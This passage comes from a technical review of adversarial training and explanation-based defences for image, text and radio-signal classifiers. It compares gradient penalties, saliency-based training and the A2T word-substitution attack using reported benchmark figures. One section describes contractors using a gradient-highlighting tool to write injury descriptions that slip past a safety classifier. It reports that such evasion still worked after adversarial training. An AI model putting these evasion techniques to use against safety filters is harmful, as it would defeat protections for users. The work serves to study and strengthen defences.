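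They also trained ImageNet models on four consumer graphics cards. They describe this as taking 50% more time than normal training, but their table gives 32.6 to 33.9 hours against 20.3, which is 61% to 67% more. The stronger of the two penalised models put the correct class among its top five guesses for 47.2% of images at $\varepsilon=2$, compared with 9.8% for an undefended model. At $\varepsilon=8$, its accuracy was only 4.1%. They lacked the resources to run multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet for comparison, so the results are evidence that the penalty can run at that scale, but not that it can compete with adversarial training there.

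### A near match for adversarial training on ImageNet

That evidence came from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern type of image network, with the loss

$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\varepsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=0.225$ adjusts for the scaling of the pixel values. The network saw only unaltered images. For comparison, they trained the same network with three-step PGD, following the best published recipe. Both runs started from a network with ordinary pretraining and lasted 100 passes. Accuracies under AutoAttack were as follows:

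| Training | Clean | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=4$ | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training, and accuracy at $\varepsilon=4$ was 4.5 points lower. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap to 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The adversarially trained network used about 128 million adversarial examples, or 100 for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, while the penalised network used none.

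The penalised network therefore needs no adversarial examples to reach any target up to 51.6%. To find out whether it also needs fewer to reach 56%, a developer would have to continue training it adversarially and count the examples. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to PGD images for one pass and reached 56.5%, but they started that run from the adversarially trained network.

The test proposed for ATEX can't settle this either. Adversarial training alone adds 56.1 points here, and it would have to add more than that after the penalty, which is impossible because it would take the network past 107.7%.

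The penalty takes the equivalent of 2.5 gradient computations per image, which is less than three-step PGD (four) but more than FGSM (two). However, FGSM training with a random start suffered catastrophic overfitting on this network. By pass 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.8% under hundred-step PGD. The penalised network never collapsed, and it was already 0.8 points ahead just before the FGSM run failed.

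On CIFAR-10 the penalty compares badly with the best one-step training. After 300 passes, a ResNet-18 trained with the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=8$, and one trained with three-step PGD reached 42.1%. N-FGSM, a one-step method, reached 44.4% on a similar network in 30 passes, using 60 gradient computations per image compared with about 750 for the penalty. The penalty may not have needed all 300 passes, but it would have to use very few to require as little computation as N-FGSM.

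It is also unclear whether the penalty beats a shorter run of PGD training on ImageNet. At the measured speeds, a developer could run about 63 passes of three-step PGD in the time the penalised run takes. Shorter schedules have reduced robustness only slightly on CIFAR-10, so comparing those 63 passes with the 100 penalised passes would be fairer than comparing 100 passes of each.

### The penalty needs a smooth network

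Why did this work when earlier attempts on large datasets had mostly disappointed? Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLU units with GeLU or SiLU, two similar functions without ReLU's kink at zero. They then trained each version for 50 passes. Accuracies under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=4$ were:

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Three-step PGD |
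|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 30.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations added one or two points with adversarial training and more than 23 with the gradient penalty. With the penalty, the ReLU network hardly trained at all, reaching only 16.9% clean accuracy. A ReLU network's gradient has jumps, so a penalty on it can also jump when the weights change, and gradient descent may not reduce it. Finlay and Oberman still got a usable defence from ReLU networks, perhaps because they used finite differences, which compare losses at two points and don't require differentiating a gradient. Even on smooth networks, performance crashed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, or when the initial learning rate was too high.

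This makes controlling for gradient size more important for ATEX, which shortens the gradient as a side effect and which Tang and colleagues tested on smooth softplus networks.

In newer work, penalising derivatives doesn't reliably produce a strong defence. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a gradient penalty and adversarial training both made two-layer networks more robust and concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels. A standard sparsity score rose from about 0.12 to 0.22 with the penalty and 0.20 with adversarial training. But a derivative penalty in *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) added only about one percentage point of accuracy under ten-step PGD at $\varepsilon=8$. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies the curvature of the activation function directly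 and evaluates it with AutoAttack.

### Checks for gradient masking

There is reason to doubt a defence that shrinks gradients, because attacks follow gradients. For example, dividing all of a model's class scores by 100 makes its gradients much smaller but doesn't remove any adversarial examples. The distance estimate $(\ell_0-L)/\|\nabla_x L\|$ explains why, because the division also brings the loss closer to $\ell_0$, so the numerator shrinks along with the denominator.

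The early evidence is the weakest on this point. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured accuracy only under one-step attacks. They also ran two multi-step attacks, but these often turned one digit into a plausible image of another, which made accuracy misleading, so they asked 11 people to judge the images instead.

They did find gradient masking in one of their baselines, defensive distillation. The distilled networks' FGSM gradients had vanished, so many of the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. Perturbations made against other networks still fooled the distilled ones. ATEX also uses distillation, so Tang and colleagues' FGSM test could have missed the same failure.

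Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, retested Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=4$. They corrected PGD for three common causes of failure: a loss so close to zero that its gradient is useless, the kinks in ReLU and max-pooling layers, and too few attack steps. Robust accuracies before and after the corrections were:

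| Training | Clean | Standard PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 87.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.7% | 65.6% | 64.8% |

Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, lost most of its apparent robustness. The gradient penalty lost almost none, but it had provided little robustness to begin with. Its high clean accuracy suggests the penalty was fairly weak, so a stronger one might have done better.

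The later results went through tougher tests. Finlay and Oberman ran four attacks, including one that uses no gradients. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but the other attacks found closer ones for a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the most thorough checks for gradient masking. Their ImageNet model kept 54% accuracy under hundred-step PGD and 51.6% under AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Doubling the iterations of the other attacks lowered the AutoAttack figure by 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks lowered it by 0.08. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained model and then applied to theirs were weaker, leaving 63.6% accuracy. If masking had hidden many adversarial examples from direct attacks, this test would probably have revealed some of them.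 On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the penalised model's accuracy by 7.1 points and the adversarially trained model's by 6.8, so masking is unlikely to explain much of the penalty's success.

### Small gradients and stable gradients

Shrinking a gradient can make its direction less stable. Take the two-dimensional loss from the section on theory, with a gradient of length $a$ and curvature $h$ at right angles to it:

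$$G(\delta)=a\,\delta_1+\tfrac h2\,\delta_2^2 .$$

With $a=1$ and $h=4$, the loss can rise by at most 2.125 within radius 1. Cutting $a$ to 0.1 makes the gradient at the image ten times smaller but only lowers the worst-case rise to 2.001, so the loss is barely safer. The explanation map also becomes much less stable, with the cosine between the gradients before and after a unit sideways move dropping from 0.24 to 0.02.

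Finlay and Oberman prove a bound that keeps the two properties apart. No perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ or less can fool the model if

$$\frac{\ell_0-L(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*}\ge\varepsilon ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm and $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its straight-line prediction. The denominator measures the gradient's size, and $\omega$ plays the same role as the $\rho$ of Qin and colleagues. A small gradient guarantees nothing when $\omega$ is large.

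Their finite differences also control $\omega$ to some extent, because any bend in the loss between $x$ and $x+hd$ affects the penalty. But $h$ was 0.01, while an attack at $\varepsilon=8$ on CIFAR-10 can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The penalty therefore only captures bends over less than 1% of the distance the attack can cover. Finlay and Oberman's estimates of $\omega$ still fell after training, so the networks became straighter than the penalty required.

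Lee and Chandrakasan's results show that this doesn't always happen. Under corrected attacks, their penalised network kept 23.2% accuracy under FGSM and 12.8% under PGD, so almost half of the images that survived the single-step attack fell to the multi-step one. The adversarially trained network kept 66.5% and 64.8%. The penalised network's gradient evidently still changed a good deal within the limit.

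Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured both properties on their ImageNet models:

| Average | No defence | Gradient penalty | Three-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hessian size | about $10^6$ | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hessian size divided by gradient length | about $10^4$ | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Departure from linearity within the limit | 0.0036 | 0.000019 | 0.000008 |

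The measure in the third row is the closest to ATEX's idea of stability, because it limits how fast the gradient can turn relative to its length. On unaltered images, the gradient penalty improved this measure as much as adversarial training did, although the loss has no curvature term. A developer could apparently get stable gradient maps on a smooth network by penalising only the gradient's size.

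Away from those images, the gradient was less stable in the penalised model than in the adversarially trained one. Its length and relative curvature both rose faster along the path towards an adversarial example. The penalised model also departed from linearity more than twice as much at points sampled throughout the limit (last row). This instability may explain the 4.5-point gap between the penalty and adversarial training. The evidence is only a correlation between two models, but it fits the curvature argument that the gradient has to stay stable over the whole distance the attacker can use.

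### Training the gradient towards a target

A developer can also train a network so that its input gradient matches a chosen target. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, used the gradients of a robust "teacher" network as the target. The student network trains only on unaltered images. One term in its loss penalises the squared difference between its input gradient and the teacher's. Another rewards it for fooling a third network trained to tell the two networks' gradients apart. The method also works when the teacher has a different architecture or learned a different task, after the teacher's last layer is briefly retrained.

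Chan and colleagues report that students were more robust than their teachers and in some cases came close to adversarial training from scratch. But the teacher itself came from adversarial training. If a developer trained it on CIFAR-10 with the original recipe of Mądry and colleagues, that would take 10.25 million adversarial examples. Training a single student would therefore save nothing, but if ten students shared the teacher, the total works out to about one million examples per student.

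Other targets for the gradients don't require a robust teacher. Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that look meaningful to people, so changing an image along the gradient for "dog" makes it look more like a dog. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an image. This raised the question of whether training a network to have such gradients could make it robust.

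Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a cosine loss for each class $c$:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\;r_c-x\big).$$

Here $r_c$ is a representative of the class, such as one training image or the average of all of them, so the target points from the current image towards the class. In another version, a diffusion model (an image generator that learns by removing noise) supplies the target. Ganz and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, and higher when training images were scarce. They also report that adding their loss to PGD training and to TRADES improved robustness by up to 2.24 points against attacks seen in training and up to 5.25 points against unseen attacks.

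The loss controls the gradient's direction but not its length. Its target is stable, since $r_c-x$ hardly changes when $x$ changes slightly. This makes the loss more similar to ATEX than the size penalties are. However, it may not save computation. With one term per class, CIFAR-10 needs ten input gradients per image, more than the seven attack steps of PGD training, and the developer has to differentiate through all ten. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the benefit was small on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

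One experiment on full ImageNet used a simpler target, training the network so that the gradient of a likely class lined up with the edges in the image. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=4$, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, with no adversarial examples and no penalty on gradient size. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the gradient's direction matters separately from its size, although training may also have made the gradients smaller.

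A small change to the target removed the benefit. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned the absolute values of the gradient with the edges, the network learned maps that followed the edges closely but was not robust. The sign of the gradient flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, and taking absolute values hid this.

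## Experiments that use explanations to make the adversarial examples

ATEX, GradAlign and EGAT all change the model to stabilise its explanations. A developer can instead leave the explanations as they are and use them to attack the model. A map of the pixels or words that matter to a prediction may shorten the search for a damaging change, so that each adversarial example takes fewer attack steps, less time or less paid labour. The model might still need just as many examples, so this would be a different saving from the one Tang and colleagues claimed.

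An explanation map can save more computation when adversarial examples are harder to find. For images it can save little, because the backward pass that produces a gradient map also produces the FGSM direction. A map only saves computation if it comes from somewhere other than the model being trained. For text the search is slow, and a map can shorten it considerably.

### Ready-made perturbations for images

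Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to do without the attack altogether. Their saliency-based adversarial training (SAT) starts from one stored saliency map per training image. If a network is close to linear around an image of class $i$, the smallest change that turns its prediction into class $j$ lies along $\nabla_x(f_j-f_i)$, where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two class scores. Finding the right $j$ would take a gradient for every class, so SAT leaves out the $f_j$ term and moves the image against the map for the correct class, along $-\nabla_x f_i$.

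This shortcut produces an effective attack, though a weaker one than PGD. At $\varepsilon=4$, an undefended network on CIFAR-100 (a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10) had 13.0% accuracy under an attack along saliency maps and 1.9% under five-step PGD.

During training, SAT changes each pixel $p$ by $\varepsilon\,\delta_p$, with $\varepsilon=8$ and

$$\delta_p=\begin{cases} z_p & \text{with probability } \alpha^t\\ -s_p & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha^t.\end{cases}$$

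Here $z_p$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, $s_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ (between $-1$ and $1$) and $\alpha$ is about 0.95. If $t$ counts passes over the data, 60% of the pixels still get random values after ten passes and about 8% after fifty. Mangla and colleagues added the random part because they noticed that PGD perturbations look random early in training and only later settle on the pixels that distinguish the classes.

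The maps for Tiny ImageNet came from boxes that people had drawn around the objects, and those for Flower-17, a small set of flower photographs, came from outlines. SAT sets $s_p$ to 1 inside the box or outline and to $-1$ outside, so the perturbation darkens the object and brightens the background. CIFAR-10 has no such annotations, so a second network, the teacher, supplied its maps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under five-step PGD, with maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that keeps only positive influences.

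| Training | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.7% | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Random noise | 61.2% | 22.9% | 2.6% |
| SAT, normally trained teacher | 10.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| SAT, adversarially trained teacher | 63.3% | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| Five-step PGD | 77.9% | 73.1% | 61.2% |
| PGD with random noise | 82.2% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| PGD with SAT, adversarially trained teacher | 80.7% | 75.1% | 62.5% |

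SAT alone is no substitute for PGD training. It beat random noise by one to four points with the better teacher, but the normally trained teacher left the network easier to fool than an undefended one.

The annotations did no better. At $\varepsilon=3$ on Tiny ImageNet, SAT and random noise both kept 0.77% accuracy, against 11.4% for PGD training. On Flower-17, SAT kept 38.9%, noise 36.2% and PGD training 70.3%. Flower-17 has only 1,360 images, and most of the published accuracies are multiples of 1/136, so the test set probably held 136 images. SAT's lead over noise would then be about four images.

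SAT probably failed because each image's map never changes, so a network can learn to resist that one perturbation and remain vulnerable to all the others. One CIFAR-100 network trained with SAT kept 56.5% accuracy under the saliency attack at $\varepsilon=8$, but only 4.2% under PGD at half that limit. If that is the reason, varying the map should help. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=4$ did rise, from 3.7% to 8.6%, when Mangla and colleagues picked at random between the maps of two quite different teachers, but this was still only a seventh of what PGD training achieved.

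The best teacher in the table was itself trained with PGD. If it trained for 100 passes, as the baseline models did, it used 5 million adversarial examples before the student's training began. SmoothGrad maps can instead come from a normally trained teacher, which needs no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon=2$, SAT reached 19.9% with SmoothGrad maps from a normally trained teacher and 21.2% with maps from an adversarially trained one, compared with 13.5% for noise and 40.1% for PGD training.

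The mixture in the last row of the table looks more useful. It perturbs each input with either PGD or SAT, chosen at random, and Mangla and colleagues report that a training pass takes 50% to 70% as long as a pass with PGD alone. That is consistent with an even split between the two methods, which would also halve the number of PGD examples per pass. But they trained their own models for 200 passes and the baselines for 100. If the mixture also ran for 200, it used about as many PGD examples as the baseline and took at least as long, even without counting the time needed to make the maps.

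The maps may not add much to the mixture either. On CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon=4$, accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 30.7% for PGD training alone, 30.6% with random noise added and 31.1% with SAT and an adversarially trained teacher. Losch and colleagues skipped the attack on half of the CIFAR-10 images without using any maps and lost less than three points, so a mixture with SAT should have to beat that result.

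### Choosing which words to replace

Attacks on text usually swap words for synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes. A text of $N$ words with $M$ possible substitutes each has $(M+1)^N-1$ altered versions, far too many to try. TextFooler, a widely used attack, therefore ranks the words by importance and replaces them one at a time, starting with the most important. It ranks them by deleting each word in turn and rerunning the model, which can take hundreds of runs for a long text.

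Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, replaced the deletions with a gradient. Their attack, A2T, scores word $i$ by

$$I_i=\|\nabla_{e_i}L\|_1 ,$$

where $e_i$ is the word's embedding. This is an explanation map for text, and one forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the words at once.

They timed three attacks on 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB collection, against BERT, a language model that developers often fine-tune to classify text:

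| Attack | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.3 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8.8 |
| A2T | 6.0 |

Gradient ranking alone halved the time. Most of A2T's remaining time saving came from using a smaller network to check that the altered text kept its meaning.

For adversarial training, Yoo and Qi ran one normal pass and then three passes with added adversarial examples, aiming for a number equal to 20% of the training set. On IMDB, the target was 4,000 successful attacks per pass. A2T succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews before adversarial training, so the first 4,000 would take roughly 9,300 attempts if the training reviews are similar. It succeeded on only 12.7% against the finished model, and at that rate attacking all 20,000 training reviews would yield about 2,500 examples. Whatever the ranking method, each successful example takes more attempts as the model becomes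 more robust.

The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against BERT before and after training with A2T. PSO draws its substitutes from a different dictionary.

| Test attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

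Training with A2T defends well against A2T, but against TextFooler it helped noticeably only on IMDB, and on Yelp TextFooler became slightly more successful. Some of the gain does not depend on using an attack, since adding about as many new texts made by ordinary data augmentation also lowered A2T's success on IMDB, to between 29.5% and 33.1%.

Yoo and Qi didn't train a model on examples made with the slower, deletion-based ranking, so we can't tell whether examples made with the faster, explanation-based ranking are less useful for training. They did vary the number of examples, which the ATEX experiment didn't. On IMDB, attacking 20% of the training set gave the most robust model, and attacking more didn't help further. Few adversarial examples were evidently enough here, but a model trained on examples made without the explanation-based ranking might have stopped improving just as early.

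Stable explanations might help this kind of attack. A2T computes its ranking once, on the original text, and then replaces several words. If the gradients change a lot after the first replacement, the ranking is out of date for the rest. In a model with stable explanations, the ranking would stay accurate for longer, and each attack might need fewer replacements. As far as I can see, this is untested.

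### Highlighting words for human attackers

Writing an adversarial example by hand takes minutes of paid work. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studied a classifier that reads a short story excerpt and flags any continuation in which someone gets hurt. Contractors tried to write continuations containing injuries that the classifier would miss.

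The contractors had a tool with two parts. It highlighted the words with the largest gradients, much as A2T ranks them, and when a contractor clicked on a word, it offered substitutes sorted by how far each would lower the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues measured the average number of minutes per successful example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
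|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by 35% before adversarial training and 41% after it. The highlighting's contribution is unknown because the contractors always had the list of substitutes as well. That list may well account for most of the reduction, and it ranks words by trying them out, without an explanation map.

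Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to make each adversarial example, with or without the tool. The final classifier had trained on 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote unaided, 12,514 automatic paraphrases and 4,904 rewrites made with the tool. Not all of these were real failures, as other contractors judged that only 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites contained an injury. Every classifier trained on 166,210 snippets in total, so the gain didn't come from extra data. But no classifier trained on equal numbers of aided and unaided examples, so the experiment can't show whether the tool's examples were as useful as the others.

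The classifier showed little sign of improvement outside the kinds of attack used in training. On 100,033 ordinary snippets, it missed 2 of 2,447 injuries before adversarial training and 2 after it. With so few misses, even halving the failure rate would be hard to detect. The contractors' later examples were mostly borderline cases, but the researchers, searching differently with the same tool, could still get descriptions of direct injury past the classifier.

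### Removing misleading parts of attacked radio signals

Researchers can also use attribution scores to choose which parts of an adversarial example the model trains on. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, did this for networks that identify which of 11 methods a radio signal uses to encode its data. They used Shapley values, which give each of a signal's 128 data points a share of the credit for the prediction. A negative value means that the point pushed the network away from the correct answer.

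They computed the values for 330 attacked signals with known labels, using a gradient-based approximation, and added them up for each of the 128 positions. They then deleted the positions with the most negative totals and fine-tuned the network on 2,000 attacked signals without those positions. A separate network detects which incoming signals have been attacked and need this treatment.

At the largest perturbation limit, the method raised accuracy over an undefended network by about 25 points under FGSM, 51 under BIM (a close relative of PGD) and 34 under PGD. It also beat ordinary adversarial training at medium and large limits, while PGD training was competitive at the smallest. The 2,000 examples are a small number, but the set-up description doesn't include a count for the adversarial training baseline, so the comparison can't show whether the method needs fewer.

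The test was also easier than the image tests. In the published algorithm, Dong and colleagues generate the attacked signals before they fine-tune the network, and the defender's labelled signals have undergone the same attack as the incoming ones. An attacker who targeted the fine-tuned network directly and knew which positions it ignores could probably do more damage.

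## Whether stable explanations and robust predictions go together in trained models

ATEX can reduce the number of adversarial examples needed only if stable explanations help to make predictions robust. Several researchers have measured both properties in trained networks, but how their results bear on ATEX depends on which property they changed. If adversarial training makes explanations more stable, that is a benefit of adversarial training, but it doesn't show that less of it is needed. Most of the evidence that stabilising explanations makes predictions more robust, as ATEX requires, comes from methods that also train on altered images.

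### What adversarial training does to explanation maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each dataset they trained one network normally, one with PGD, and one with PGD and an extra smoothing block. They then computed gradient maps and Integrated Gradients for 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly, and measured three properties of the maps:

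- Sparsity, by the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have the same score and close to 1 if a single pixel has all of it.
- Input-side stability, by how similar the map stays when random noise is added to the image.
- Output-side stability, by how much the map changes relative to the change in the model's class scores. A lower value means a more stable map.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sparsity, gradient map | Output-side measure, gradient map | Output-side measure, Integrated Gradients |
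|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
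| ImageNette, normal | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| ImageNette, PGD | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| ImageNette, PGD with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, on all three datasets, more stable under noise. Hahnemann and colleagues found an effect in the same direction under a deliberate attack on Grad-CAM maps. But output-side stability got worse in every case. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the explanation can change noticeably even when the model's scores hardly change.

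That conclusion needs some care, because of how the output-side measure works. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\big\|\,(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\big\|}{\|z(x)-z(x')\|},$$

where $z$ stands for the class scores and $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. Adversarial training makes the scores change less, which shrinks the denominator. Suppose a small change to the image alters a normal network's map by 60% and its scores by 3, and alters a robust network's map by 40% and its scores by 1. The measure doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, although the robust network's map changed less.

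The numerator has a similar problem because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore counts as much as a doubling of the most important pixel. Sparser maps have more pixels near zero, so this measure may penalise adversarial training partly for making maps sparse. ATEX defines stability by comparing the maps directly, without using the scores, so the noise test is the more relevant of the two.

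Some of the differences are also small. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the smoothed network's value as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. That gap is almost as large as the difference between normal and adversarial training.

The effect of adversarial training isn't universal either. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites work outside image classification in which adversarial training made explanations less faithful to the model.

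### Smoothing the maps did not add robustness

The smoothing block was Bhusal and colleagues' remedy for the loss of output-side stability. It blurs the activations $A$ of an early layer with a small Gaussian filter $\mathcal G$, remixes the channels and adds the result back:

$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G(A)\big).$$

Adding the block to PGD training made the maps more stable under noise, especially at moderate to high noise levels, and output-side stability recovered at least slightly in every case. The smoothed maps also got the highest ratings in a study of 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. They averaged 3.33 on a five-point scale for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, compared with 2.99 for PGD training and 2.08 for normal training.

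For the ATEX claim, the accuracies matter more. On CIFAR-10, both PGD-trained networks were trained for 70,000 updates on batches of 128, or about 9 million adversarial examples each. The network with the more stable maps was no more robust, at 53.9% compared with 54.3%. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.9 points less robust, and on ImageNette it was 1.3 points more robust but its clean accuracy was 4.2 points lower. If stability made each adversarial example more effective, the smoothed networks should have become more robust from the same number of examples, at least if the effect lasts to the end of training.

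The robust accuracies are hard to interpret. The stated perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.1, which is about 25 on the 0–255 scale and three times the usual limit. An accuracy of 54.3% at that limit would be extraordinarily high, so either the pixel values were on another scale or the test attack was milder than the training attack. This uncertainty makes comparisons with other studies unreliable, but it matters less for comparing networks within this study.

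### Changing the explanations while keeping adversarial training fixed

A more deliberate attempt to separate the two properties is Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*. They measured explanation robustness with a targeted attack. The attacker alters a "victim" image $x_v$ so that its map resembles the map of a different image $x_t$, and the explanation loss is the distance that remains:

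$$\mathcal L_e=\big\|I(x_v+\delta)-I(x_t)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $I$ is the explanation map. A high loss at the end of the attack means it failed, so the researchers count the explanation as robust. Testing all pairs would take too long, so they sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters with similar features and took 15 images from each, which gives 22,350 ordered pairs.

They first varied classification robustness by training a small convolutional network with TRADES and raising the weight of its penalty from 0 to 10. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 34.9%, but the attack on explanations remained almost equally effective. It reduced the explanation loss from 10.4 to 6.2 (in units of $10^{-7}$) in the undefended network and from 18.6 to 11.6 in the most robust one, leaving 60% and 62% of the original loss. Comparing only the final losses would therefore make the link between robust accuracy and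 stable explanations look stronger than it was.

The starting distance probably rose because adversarial training makes maps sparser. Suppose the scores in each map add up to 1. If two maps spread their scores evenly over 100 pixels each, with no overlap, their squared distance is 0.02. If each map has its whole score on a different pixel, their squared distance is 2. A model with sparse maps can therefore have a high explanation loss without being harder to manipulate.

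Next they changed the explanations directly. Their method, SEP, adds a term to PGD training:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $x'$ is the adversarial example and $\zeta$ is random noise. A positive $\lambda$ penalises changes in the map and a negative $\lambda$ rewards them. These are their CIFAR-10 results for maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, with the share of the distance left after the attack worked out from their losses:

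| Network and training | Loss before attack | Loss after attack | Share left | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, PGD | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% | 35.11% |
| Small network, changes penalised | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% | 35.25% |
| Small network, changes rewarded | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% | 34.86% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 32.0 | 21.9 | 68% | 29.09% |
| ResNet-18, changes penalised | 12.0 | 8.0 | 67% | 29.69% |
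| ResNet-18, changes rewarded | 70.2 | 36.3 | 52% | 29.32% |

The final explanation loss varied sixfold on the small network and more than fourfold on the ResNet-18, while robust accuracy stayed within 0.6 points. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that robust explanations and robust predictions aren't inherently linked.

By their measure, however, the network trained to have *unstable* maps has the most robust explanations. The paper's introduction describes flattening the explanation loss as harmful to explanation robustness, but its conclusion describes the same change as an improvement. The penalty also lets a network give every image a similar map, a loophole that Hahnemann and colleagues closed. The drop in starting distance from 16.9 to 3.6 suggests that the small network did this to some extent.

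The positive-$\lambda$ runs penalised changes in the map throughout training, used the same number of adversarial examples as plain PGD, and gained practically no robustness. The result also held in many, but not all, of the runs with other maps and datasets. With plain gradient maps on the ResNet-18, penalising changes raised robust accuracy from 29.1% to 37.7%, but rewarding changes also raised it, to 32.3%. On the small network, both lowered it to about 30%, so there is no consistent direction.

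The Fashion-MNIST results for the PGD-trained small network look unreliable, because the network scored 62.9% on clean images and 74.0% under attack. A proper attack can't raise accuracy, since the attacker can leave the image unaltered.

### Training for stable attributions

Singh, Kumari and colleagues, in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a method called ART. It trains the gradient map for the correct class to resemble the image itself. The image hardly changes under a small perturbation, so a map that always resembles it can't change much either. If $g(x)$ is the gradient map,

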